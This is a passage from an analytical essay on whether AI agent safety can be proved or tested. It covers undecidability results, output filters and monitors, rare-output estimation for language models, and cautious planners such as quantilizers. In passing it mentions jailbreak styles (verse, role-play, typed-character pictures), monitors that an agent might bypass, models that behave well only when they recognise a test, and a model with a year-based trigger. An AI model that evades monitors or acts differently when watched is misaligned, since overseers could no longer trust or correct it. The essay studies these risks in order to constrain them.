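The infinitely many programs on which the search fails could all be strange ones that nobody would write, and the theorem doesn't imply that it fails on any particular program. A better guesser also finds more flaws for the same money, which is very useful to whoever has to fix them. But when it finds no flaws, that doesn't prove there are none.

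Some rules are even harder to check than prohibitions. Pérez-Acle considers the rule that every customer must eventually get an answer. A finite record can't show a breach, because a customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer. It can't show compliance either, because the next customer may never get one. On a power grid, "restore supply after every fault" has the same problem. Adding a deadline, as in "restore supply within an hour", means that a breach happens at a definite moment that anyone can observe, but a finite record still can't show compliance.

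### Real computers are finite

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory and time, which no real machine has. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle someone could check them all. Kang and Kim accept this but doubt that it helps. A controller with just 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

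A time limit also makes the question answerable. If a program may run for only an hour, an inspector can run it for an hour in a sealed environment and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answered well before the hour was up, the program would still have time to do the opposite.

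Such programs seem to be rare. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that short tests usually gave the right answer, and that the difficulty is adversarial rather than typical. This is only mildly reassuring, because the programs an AI system writes to reach a goal are not random.

### One program instead of all programs

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge, 2021) argues that the undecidability theorems are about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

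The reply is correct, and recent mathematics illustrates it. The Riemann hypothesis has an equivalent form that a computer can check one whole number at a time. Imagine a program that looks for an exception and cuts off a city's power if it finds one. At the start of November 2026, nobody could have certified that program as safe. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released the computer-checked proof of the hypothesis he had found with Claude, and a certificate for the same program followed from it, although Turing's theorem still held.

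A finite proof can cover infinitely many cases by means of an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that no step can destroy. Suppose a controller begins with a target of 400 kilovolts, changes the target by one kilovolt at a time, and never raises it from 420. The invariant is that the target is at most 420. It holds at the start. A step upwards happens only from 419 or below, so no step breaks it. The target therefore never exceeds 420, whatever requests arrive and however long the controller runs. Nobody has to go through the cases one by one, so the number of possible states doesn't matter. (The proof is about the target, and whether the voltage on the wires follows it is a question about the grid.)

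Engineers have done this for software that people use. Kang and Kim cite seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a formal proof, checked by a program, that seL4's code does what its specification requires. The proof covers every possible run of seL4, although no checker can settle such claims for all programs.

The reply has limits. Kang and Kim note that some safe programs have no proof of safety within a given mathematical theory, so a designer can't count on finding one after building the system. They recommend building a system so that the proof exists before anyone deploys it. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, point out that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe as a group, so a proof about one system may not cover two together. For example, if two lines supply a hospital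 and two agents may each disconnect a different one, neither agent can cut the hospital off alone, but together they can.

### Agents that write and run their own code

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply. They grant that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, but argue that problems like epidemics and climate change need unrestricted machines. CSER answers that designers could build even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary subroutines.

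That answer is less convincing now, because many of today's agents routinely write and run programs. This is central to Franco and Gershenson's argument. They describe an agent that runs one program and, if that program stops, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires solving the halting problem for the first program. This is true even if the language model inside the agent is finite and well understood, because the problem comes from the agent's tools. If memory and running time are limited, the question becomes decidable, but it is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

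Much depends on their definition of an unsafe run, which is any run in which the agent requests a program that computes the same function as some dangerous program. By Rice's theorem, no filter can catch all such programs and let everything else through. A grid operator has a different concern, because what an agent computes in a sealed environment doesn't affect the grid as long as no harmful command gets out. A filter on outgoing commands can reject a target of 435 kilovolts without analysing the program that produced the number.

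Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) build on this idea in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, proposing that AI systems be made only from parts that are guaranteed to stop. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always stops. If its input has L bits, someone could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs, though a message of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each would require about 10²⁴⁰⁸ tests. Their more practical design adds a judge, a program that approves or rejects each output. If the judge rejects an output, the system sends a harmless default instead. The judge therefore approves every output that leaves the system, and the proof of this doesn't depend on how the network works.

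The guarantee can fail once the network runs in a loop, as it does in an agent, because the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues therefore add a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. Even so, a judge that looks at one command at a time could approve a hundred individually harmless switching operations that together cause a blackout. To prevent this, the judge would have to keep track of the state of the grid. Kang and Kim add that a monitor blocks only what passes through it, so someone must also show that nothing can bypass it. The judge also needs a definition of what is acceptable. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable system is not necessarily aligned, so the title of the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), overstates the result.

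Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this approach certifies only one fixed system at one moment. No algorithm can certify a rule across all possible finite systems, and none can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will stay safe after it modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they do.

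The two impossibility results hold, but the conclusion is too strong. If engineers retrain the grid agent every night but leave the filter on its commands alone, the agent's behaviour keeps changing while the proof that no command exceeds 420 kilovolts stays valid. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality. The owner of a power grid would hardly notice this sacrifice, though it would matter to someone who wanted a system free to rewrite every part of itself, including the filter.

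### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

Guardrails are the rules and filters that developers put around a model to block forbidden requests. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) offers a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST, where Apostol Vassilev works, presented the result in June 2026 as an extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI.

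The theorem concerns statements of the form "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt. Suppose a checker could confirm such a statement for some x. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted a proof of the statement for some x, and print that x. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about 20 bits to store when n is a million. For large n, the program is therefore much shorter than n bits, yet it prints x, which contradicts the statement. So there are true statements of this kind that no checker can confirm.

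Vassilev infers from this that for any policy, some prompts will evade it. The argument depends on this inference, which doesn't hold. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that prints the prompt, and a filter can block a request for bomb-making instructions without that information. The proof even takes x from the set of prompts that the policy blocks. A system that refuses every prompt is also a counterexample, because it has one rule and no prompt evades it.

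Such a system is useless, so a sounder argument would require guardrails to let every harmless request through as well. Pérez-Acle's theorem shows that this task is impossible for a gatekeeper that judges arbitrary programs. The result wouldn't apply to every system, however. An operator who lets users choose from a list of 200 commands, instead of typing free text, can check all 200.

Vassilev advises searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and preparing to recover quickly. This is good advice, but the evidence for it is the long record of successful attacks, including requests written in verse, as role-play, and as pictures made of typed characters.

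### Yampolskiy on control

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He chooses the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts only complete safety because he thinks partial safety is meaningless when human survival is at stake.

One of Yampolskiy's arguments is that neither keeping control of an AI nor delegating control to it gives people both control and safety. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under "explicit control" the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under "delegated control" it drives the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has calculated that exercise would do more good. People who keep control can give foolish or malicious orders, and they lose control if they delegate it to the AI.

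The dilemma depends on treating control as all or nothing. Yampolskiy himself describes options in between, such as a car that pulls over at the first safe place, and these look like a reasonable mixture of human and AI control. Engineers also build limits that apply to both, such as a hardware lock on a power grid that can reject a dangerous command whether a person or an AI system sent it. Yampolskiy could answer that a superintelligence would find a way around any lock. That may be true, but it is a claim about the system's abilities and does not follow from the dilemma.

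Yampolskiy also observes that nobody has proved the control problem to be solvable. This is a fair criticism of people who assume that it is, but it doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable. He considers the hardest case, a self-improving superintelligence. A solution for that case would probably carry over to simpler systems, but an impossibility result would not. Yampolskiy accepts that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe can be verified and is "in every sense fully controllable", and he leaves the cases in between for later work. A grid agent with fixed code and a short list of permitted commands is one of those cases.

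### *The Alignment Trap*

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility". The soundest concerns how hard it is to check that a policy is safe. For any logical formula with m yes-or-no variables, one can build a policy that acts safely exactly in those situations where the formula is true. The policy is safe in all 2ᵐ situations only if the formula is always true, and no known method tests this quickly for every formula. A single counterexample would disprove the policy's safety, so the asymmetry that Kang and Kim describe appears here too, even though the number of situations is finite.

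This result depends on requiring the checker to handle every policy in a class rich enough to encode any formula. Yao defends the focus on the worst case by arguing that a capable AI will seek out the rare situations in which safety fails. That is a reason to consider the worst situation for a given policy, which a proof of safety already covers. But the theorem is about the policy that is hardest to verify. Designers can choose one that is easy to verify, and Yao agrees that formal guarantees remain possible for systems of limited capability.

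Yao's argument also relies on the claim that safe neural networks have "measure zero", meaning that they take up no volume in the space of possible networks, so training would almost certainly miss them. The proof looks faulty. Yao defines a safety margin, counts a network as safe if its margin is at least ε, and argues that some tiny change to any safe network will push the margin below ε. But Yao also states that the margin varies continuously with the network's weights, so a network whose margin is comfortably above ε will stay above ε after any small enough change. Any such network is surrounded by other safe ones, and together they have some volume. In Yao's own experiment, about 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met a looser standard of safety.

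According to a related theorem, only 1 in 2 to the power 2ᵐ policies is safe, but the theorem assumes that exactly one behaviour is safe, and usually many are. If nine out of ten actions are safe in each of 100 situations, about one in 38,000 randomly chosen policies is safe in all of them. If engineers remove the unsafe action from each situation, every policy is safe.

### What an operator can ask for

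These results rule out a general test that an inspector could apply to any agent a company delivered, but they don't rule out a proof of "never" for a defined property of a defined system. The operator of a national grid could still ask the company to supply a proof with the agent. Finding a proof may take years or be impossible, but checking one is mechanical and always finishes.

The difficulty is then choosing what to prove. Proving "the agent never sends a command above 420 kilovolts" is feasible, because the claim concerns only the agent's software and the filter on its commands. Proving "the agent never causes a blackout" also requires a mathematical description of the grid. Proving "the agent never harms anyone" requires a definition of harm as well, and people don't agree on one.

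## What testing can and cannot establish

An operator who cannot get a proof can still run the agent many times and count the blackouts. Benchmarks count harms in this way for office and coding tasks, where agents cause harm often enough to measure. Blackouts should be much rarer, so most test series would record none. The strength of that evidence depends primarily on the number of runs.

### The rule of three

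Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers look for the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. If p were higher than 3/n, fewer than one test series in 20 would come out clean. This does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the tests.

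| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure probability | Time needed at one trial an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 12.5 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.4 years |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 340 years |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 340,000 years |

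To show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, a single unit would have to run for about 340,000 years without failing. If it failed once, the upper limit on its failure rate would rise to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of hours run, and the whole run would have to last about 540,000 years. To show a yearly blackout risk below one in 10,000, the grid operator would need 30,000 years without a blackout, or 833 years if 36 countries each ran one such agent.

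When some trials fail, testers can use a Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives a lower and an upper limit on p. After x failures in n trials, the upper limit of a 95% interval is the value of p at which the chance of x or fewer failures is 2.5%. The lower limit is the value at which the chance of x or more failures is 2.5%. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about 3.7/n. This upper limit is higher than 3/n because the interval splits its 5% chance of error between the two ends.

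### One failure in a billion hours

Some safety-critical software has had to meet the target in the last row of the table. That requirement prompted Littlewood and Strigini to write *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), as they recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They concluded that such requirements are often near or beyond the state of the art, more often for demonstrating the reliability than for achieving it, so a program may well be reliable enough even if no one can show that it is.

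Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write two versions of a program and the system fails only if both versions fail together. If the failures were independent, each version could fail about once in 32,000 hours, a rate that takes 11 years of testing to show. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. If one failure in 1,000 were shared, the pair would fail about 30 times as often as the target allows, and ruling out shared failures that rare would take nearly as much testing as showing that a single program meets the target.

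*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability with such testing is very difficult.

One of the three main replies is that many units can share the testing. But 10,000 aircraft running the same software for ten hours a day would still take 82 years to complete 3 billion hours, and their passengers would be exposed to any failures during that time.

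Another approach is to test faster, in simulation. A thousand computers, each simulating flight at 1,000 times normal speed, would get through 3 billion hours in 125 days. The main obstacle is now the simulator's accuracy, because it would have to be right about conditions that occur once in a billion hours, which its designers have probably never seen.

The last reply is that testers do not start from ignorance, since they know how the software was designed and how similar software performed. This is reasonable, but then nearly all the confidence in the software comes from that prior evidence rather than from the test. Suppose the software fails either once in a billion hours or once in 100,000. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the odds on the better rate rise by a factor of only 1.1. Someone who does start from ignorance, and treats all failure rates as equally likely, should conclude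 after t hours without a failure that the chance of another t hours without one is only 50%. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars are an easier case, because human drivers set a much lower standard than aircraft software. RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its baseline. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same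 fleet.

By January 2025, the driverless taxis of the American company Waymo had covered 56.7 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) estimated that the taxis had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers would have had, with a 95% interval from 39% to 99%. Several of the researchers work for Waymo. The distance was too short to show whether the taxis also cause fewer deaths. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on the estimated death rate would have been 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate.

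Waymo's total had reached 127 million miles by the end of September 2025. At that pace the fleet would pass 275 million about 17 months later, and sooner if it kept growing. The first reply to Littlewood and Strigini therefore works quite well for cars. But the miles come from a series of software versions, and a good record for last year's version is only indirect evidence about this year's. Most of the evidence also came from driving on public roads, after the decision to allow it.

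### Rare outputs of language models

Testing a language model is much cheaper than testing a car, but people use it far more. Anthropic gives the example of a trick for bypassing a model's safety training that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in real use.

A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so one harmless answer is weak evidence that the next answer to the same request will be harmless. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it picked the most likely word at every step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

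Testers can avoid most of that effort with importance sampling. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected their estimates for the change. If an answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model, it counts as one thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method works only if the altered model does the same kinds of harm as the original.

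In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied much rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used tiny models with one to four layers and asked how often a random input would make a particular word, or piece of a word, the model's top choice. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to find the true probabilities, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

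Some methods searched for inputs that triggered the output and reweighted them as above. Another method recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both beat plain sampling, and the search methods did best.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, the search methods often find no trigger and return an estimate of exactly zero. Recombining parts avoids this but tends to overestimate, because the parts are not independent. In an audit of catastrophic risk, overestimating is the better mistake, because a zero from a failed search could persuade an operator that a dangerous output is impossible.

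Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used a staged search to reach rare behaviour. They start with random prompts, keep those that bring the model closest to the behaviour, generate variations of them and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts qualify at each stage, five stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000. This took as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the behaviour was writing excessively long answers. But a failure probability depends on the prompts as well as the model. These prompts come from a mathematical recipe rather than from users, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

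### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) used near misses to forecast failures that had not yet happened. For each test prompt, they measured the probability p that the model would do something harmful and converted it into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest-scoring prompts, they found that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score decreases roughly linearly as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

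For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one in 10⁶ chance of producing harm, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 should have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. A test with 1,000 prompts would probably have recorded no harm.

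When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This helps a developer who wants to know whether a problem will appear next week or next year, but it is less useful to someone who must stay below a fixed limit, because a tenfold error could separate an acceptable system from an unacceptable one. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones.

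Natural prompts can break that assumption. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured how likely the response was to begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. This can happen when a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test set, so the line describes only the other prompts.

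Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast, by training the model so that its worst failures lie closer to the forecast line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. The method probably helps only with kinds of input that appear in the training data.

### A limit from below

All these methods give estimates, but Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sought provable limits in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They fix one prompt and treat the model's possible answers as a tree. Each branch adds a word or part of a word, and the model assigns it a probability. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities along its path.

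The tree of possible answers is too large to search completely, but a partial search can still set a lower limit on the total probability of harm by adding up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Once a partial answer is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the search can add the whole branch's probability without exploring it further. To choose where to look, Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, then follow branches that are both fairly likely and similar to the harmful ones. If this method chose branches poorly, the limit would be less informative but still valid.

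In one test, researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive and let it generate about 1,000 words or parts of words. Ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful answer ran from 0 to 5.2%. A tree search raised the lower limit to about 4 in 10 million. With a larger model, Phi-4, and a similar question, the interval ran from 0 to about 26%, and the tree search at the same setting gave a lower limit of 2 in 100 trillion.

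The upper limits are high because the tests included few answers. By the formula for zero failures, an upper limit of 5.2% corresponds to about 69 complete answers, and 26% to only 12. With a million answers and no failures, the upper limit would have been about 3.7 in a million.

The paper's main result is a lower limit on how often a model does harm, so it can disprove "never" but cannot show that harm is rare. A model that does harm at least 4 times in 10 million may do it once in 50. Further searching can only raise this limit. Even disproving "never" depends on how harm is defined. In these two tests, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names, so a refusal that mentioned one would also have counted.

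Many language models cannot be guaranteed never to produce harmful text, whatever tests they pass. With unrestricted random sampling, the model gives every possible next word some probability, however small, so every harmful text has some chance of appearing. To rule out a particular text, a developer has to use other means, such as a filter on the system's output.

### Adding up the gaps

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, propose a way to turn tests into an upper limit for AI systems that control machines, such as cars and robots. Engineers first mark out a set of situations in which they can prove that the system is safe. For all other situations, they have to show that

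observed failure rate + sampling error + system gap + environment gap < θ,

where θ is the highest risk they will accept. The observed rate comes from simulation. The sampling error allows for the limited number of runs. The system gap is the difference in risk between the simulated machine and the real one, and the environment gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. The last term has to cover any dangerous situation that the simulator never produces, or produces too seldom.

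This is more honest than reporting the simulated failure rate alone. Suppose the grid operator sets θ at one blackout in 10,000 years and simulates 100,000 independent years without one. The sampling error is then about 3 in 100,000, which leaves 7 in 100,000 for the two gaps together. More simulation would reduce the sampling error but not the gaps. The operator would need about 43,000 years without a blackout on the real grid to show from experience alone that the gaps were that small.

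He and colleagues suggest comparing simulated and real data statistically and correcting the simulator where they differ. That should work for ordinary days, because there are many records of them, but it can do little for a combination of faults that has never occurred. Engineers may know enough physics to limit the gap between simulation and reality in other ways, but the assurance then comes from their model of the grid rather than the number of tests.

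He and colleagues say that engineers must also repeat the calculation after every update to the system, and they know of no effective solution for updates that is used in practice. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, lists poor coverage and a lack of relevance to real use among the weaknesses of testing and simulation.

### A plan that runs only once

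Every limit in this section assumes repeated trials, which may not be possible for a large problem. For example, the operator of a national grid would carry out a plan to rebuild it only once. If the plan succeeded, the upper limit on its probability of failure, at 95% confidence, would still be 95%.

Dividing the work into smaller steps does not create more evidence. An agent that acts every five minutes takes about 105,000 steps a year. After a year without a blackout, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 105,000 per step, or about three blackouts over the next year. Counting days or hours would give the same yearly limit. The steps are also not independent, because neighbouring ones share the same weather, demand and hidden faults.

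The operator could count other countries' grids as trials, but their equipment is different, so success on one grid is only weak evidence about another. Alternatively, the agent could carry out its plan a million times in a simulator, but every run would share any mistake in the simulator. If the simulated generators disconnected at the wrong voltage, repeating the run would not reveal the error.

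Testing is much better suited to small operations that recur within a plan, such as disconnecting a line for maintenance. An agent can do this thousands of times under varied conditions, and engineers can reverse most of its mistakes. Operations that are safe individually can still combine into an unsafe plan.

Conditions can also change after the tests. Suppose an agent causes a blackout on half of all days with a certain rare combination of heat and low wind, and on no other days. If such days make up one in 10,000, its daily risk is one in 20,000. If the climate changes and they become one in 100, the risk rises to one in 200, although the agent has not changed. An agent can also cause such a change itself, since a plan that rearranges the grid changes the conditions for its later steps. A model may also recognise a test and behave well only then. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton,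 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

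## Limits on harm from cautious choice of plans

Testing provides little evidence about a plan that runs only once, but designers can restrict how an agent chooses the plan. Researchers have proved limits on harm for a few such restrictions. These proofs rely on something people already trust, such as the plans that engineers would make themselves, whereas an impact penalty requires a measure of how much each plan changes the world.

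### Choosing at random from the best plans

An agent that always picks the plan with the highest score may pick one that scores well only because the score leaves something out. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a more cautious agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of plans, such as the plans people would make, each weighted by how likely people are to make it. It ranks these plans by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of them at random.

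Suppose engineers are equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans for a power grid, and ten of those plans would cause a blackout. An agent that picks the highest-scoring plan is certain to cause a blackout if that plan is one of the ten. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans. Even if these include all ten dangerous plans, the chance of a blackout is 10%, compared with 1% for a plan picked at random from all 1,000.

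The general argument is just as short. Let γ(a) be the base probability of plan a and c(a) the harm it does, which cannot be negative. The quantilizer drops every plan outside the best fraction q and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by 1/q, so that they add up to 1. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so

expected harm ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

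This holds for any c, so nobody has to specify harm in advance, which is a considerable advantage because people disagree so much about what harm is. However, c must measure harm without subtracting benefits. Otherwise, if the base plans did as much good as harm on average, their net harm would be zero, and the formula would wrongly limit the quantilizer's net harm to zero.

Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same limit does better. If a rule must respect the limit for every possible kind of harm, it cannot make any plan more than 1/q times as likely, because all the harm might come from that one plan. The rule gets the highest expected score by giving the best plans as much probability as this restriction allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

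One objection is that an agent looking for a good enough result might get it by building a second agent that maximises the score. MIRI replies that a quantilizer can avoid this if people would rarely choose such a plan, because the limit applies to this plan too.

### Why larger problems weaken the limit

Suppose a share p of the base plans would solve the problem. If q is larger than p, the quantilizer keeps some plans that don't solve it, and its chance of success is at most p/q. A designer who wants to be confident of success therefore has to set q close to p. If a plan from the base distribution has a chance h of causing severe harm, the quantilizer's chance of causing it is then at most about h/p. The table shows this limit when h is one in 100 million.

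| Share of base plans that solve the problem (p) | Limit on the chance of severe harm (h/p) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a billion | None |

In the last row the formula gives 10, which sets no limit because no probability exceeds 1. Large problems tend to belong near the bottom of the table. If people get each step of a plan right one time in ten, and the steps are independent, a three-step problem has a p of one in 1,000 and a nine-step problem one in a billion. People also want help most with the problems they rarely solve themselves.

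A larger q restores the limit but makes success unlikely. When p is one in a billion and q is one in 1,000, the chance of harm is at most one in 100,000, but the chance of success is one in a million. If the operator can recognise a working plan before running it, discarding plans until a working one appears has the same effect as setting q equal to p. If the operator has to run each plan to find out whether it works, one success is expected in a million runs, and the limit on the expected number of disasters over those runs is again 10.

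Choosing one step at a time doesn't avoid the problem either. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make each step up to ten times as likely, so it can make a particular sequence of nine steps up to a billion times as likely. If human operators had an independent 1% chance of disconnecting each of three lines into a city, they would disconnect all three once in a million times, but the quantilizer might do so once in 1,000. This is one reason quantilizers behave poorly in repeated decisions, a weakness that MIRI acknowledges.

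The chance of harm reaches the limit of h/p only in the worst case, where every harmful base plan also solves the problem. If harmful plans are no more common among the solutions than among other plans, the chance stays at one in 100 million however small p is. This condition may nearly hold for scheduling maintenance. It is less plausible for rebuilding a national grid, because the rare plans that succeed probably make larger changes than most. An operator could study whether it holds, but would need facts about the grid that the theorem does not include.

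### Staying close to an imitation of people

Nobody has a list of every plan that engineers would make, so in practice the base distribution would come from a model that has learned to imitate people. Developers of language models already do something similar. When they train a model by reinforcement learning, they often penalise it for departing from an earlier version that mostly imitates human writing. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

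KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/γ(a)),

where π is the new policy and γ is the base. For a quantilizer, this is at most ln(1/q), or about 6.9 when q is one in 1,000.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains why this can fail when the base is a Bayesian imitator. Such an imitator averages the predictions of many models of the person, weighting each model by its posterior, which is its probability given the evidence. The evidence has ruled out most of the wrong models in familiar situations, but the remaining models may make different predictions in a new one.

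For example, suppose a grid's operators would never cut off a certain city during a rare kind of fault that has never happened. If models with a total posterior of 1% predict that the operators would cut the city off, the imitator gives this action a probability of 1%. An agent that always takes the action has a divergence of only ln 100, or about 4.6, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the real operators. A large problem makes such cases more likely because it takes the agent into more situations that people have never faced.

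The paper describes staying close to the imitator as implementing the rule "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". The proposed remedy is a stricter rule, "Don't do anything I might never do". A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. Some plausible models give zero probability to the operators cutting off the city, so the pessimistic imitator does too. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

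A parameter α determines how unlikely a model must be before the imitator ignores it. When α is small enough, a penalty for departing from the pessimistic imitator restricts the agent at least as much as a penalty for departing from the trusted person's real policy. However, a small α can also mean that the plausible models overlap very little. In the extreme case, every action has a probability of zero and the agent can only ask for help.

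### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply pessimism to the consequences of actions. Their agent considers many world models, which are mathematical descriptions of how actions change the world. At each step, it does the following:

1. It updates the posterior of each world model.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until together they cover a fraction β of the posterior, such as 95%.
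3. It finds the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of these models.
4. It estimates how well a human mentor would do, using one world model and one model of the mentor, both drawn at random from the posterior. If the mentor seems likely to do better by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case reward is zero whatever the agent does, the mentor chooses the next action.

The main theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened, such as a blackout. Let w be the prior probability (the probability before any evidence) of a "doomsday" model that matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

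1 − (1 − β)/w.

The proof relies on the doomsday model and the true model making identical predictions until E happens, so evidence before then can't change the ratio of their posteriors. The true model's posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior, so the same holds for the doomsday model. If β is close enough to 1, the doomsday model therefore stays in the set, and any policy that causes E has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then chooses another policy or lets the mentor act.

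Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even be able to recognise it when it happens. This is an advantage over having a human approve each step. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who would never cause a complicated disaster by accident might still fail to recognise one in the agent's actions.

If w is one in a million and the operator accepts a 1% chance that the agent causes the event, β must be 99.999999%, so the set leaves out only world models that together have one hundred-millionth of the posterior. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculation is intractable unless the models are very simple. The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the models and that real rewards never fall to zero.

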